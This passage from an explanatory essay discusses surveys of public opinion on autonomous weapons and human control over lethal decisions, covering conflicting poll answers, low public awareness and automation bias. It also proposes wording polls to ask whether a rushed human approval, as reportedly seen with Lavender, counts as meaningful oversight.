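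The same respondents can give answers that seem to conflict. In the nine-country survey, Americans gave an average of 6.05 out of 7 to the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. They also rated a system that destroys enemy units "without human intervention" as slightly more appropriate than not. In ARI's poll, only 11% disagreed that lethal decisions should involve meaningful human judgment, but 29% would let AI weapons decide alone. The general principle is easy to endorse, and respondents may not connect it with a particular weapon.

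Many people have probably not thought much about the subject. Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026) reports that only 8% of Americans polled had heard "a lot" about the military's use of AI in the Iran war.

Even firm public opinion cannot show that human approval protects anyone. *Algorithmic Aversion* also reports a separate survey of another 300 Americans, who put the risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. These were guesses, and only testing the drones could show whether they were right. Some participants in the main experiment said they trusted a trained person to tell civilians from fighters, but the experiments on automation bias show that people often accept a machine's mistakes.

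A better poll would describe the human's part in the decision. It could ask whether a person's approval is enough if they have 20 seconds and see only what the software has selected, as reportedly happened with Lavender. The answers would show whether people want only a human's approval for each attack or also expect that human to check the target properly.
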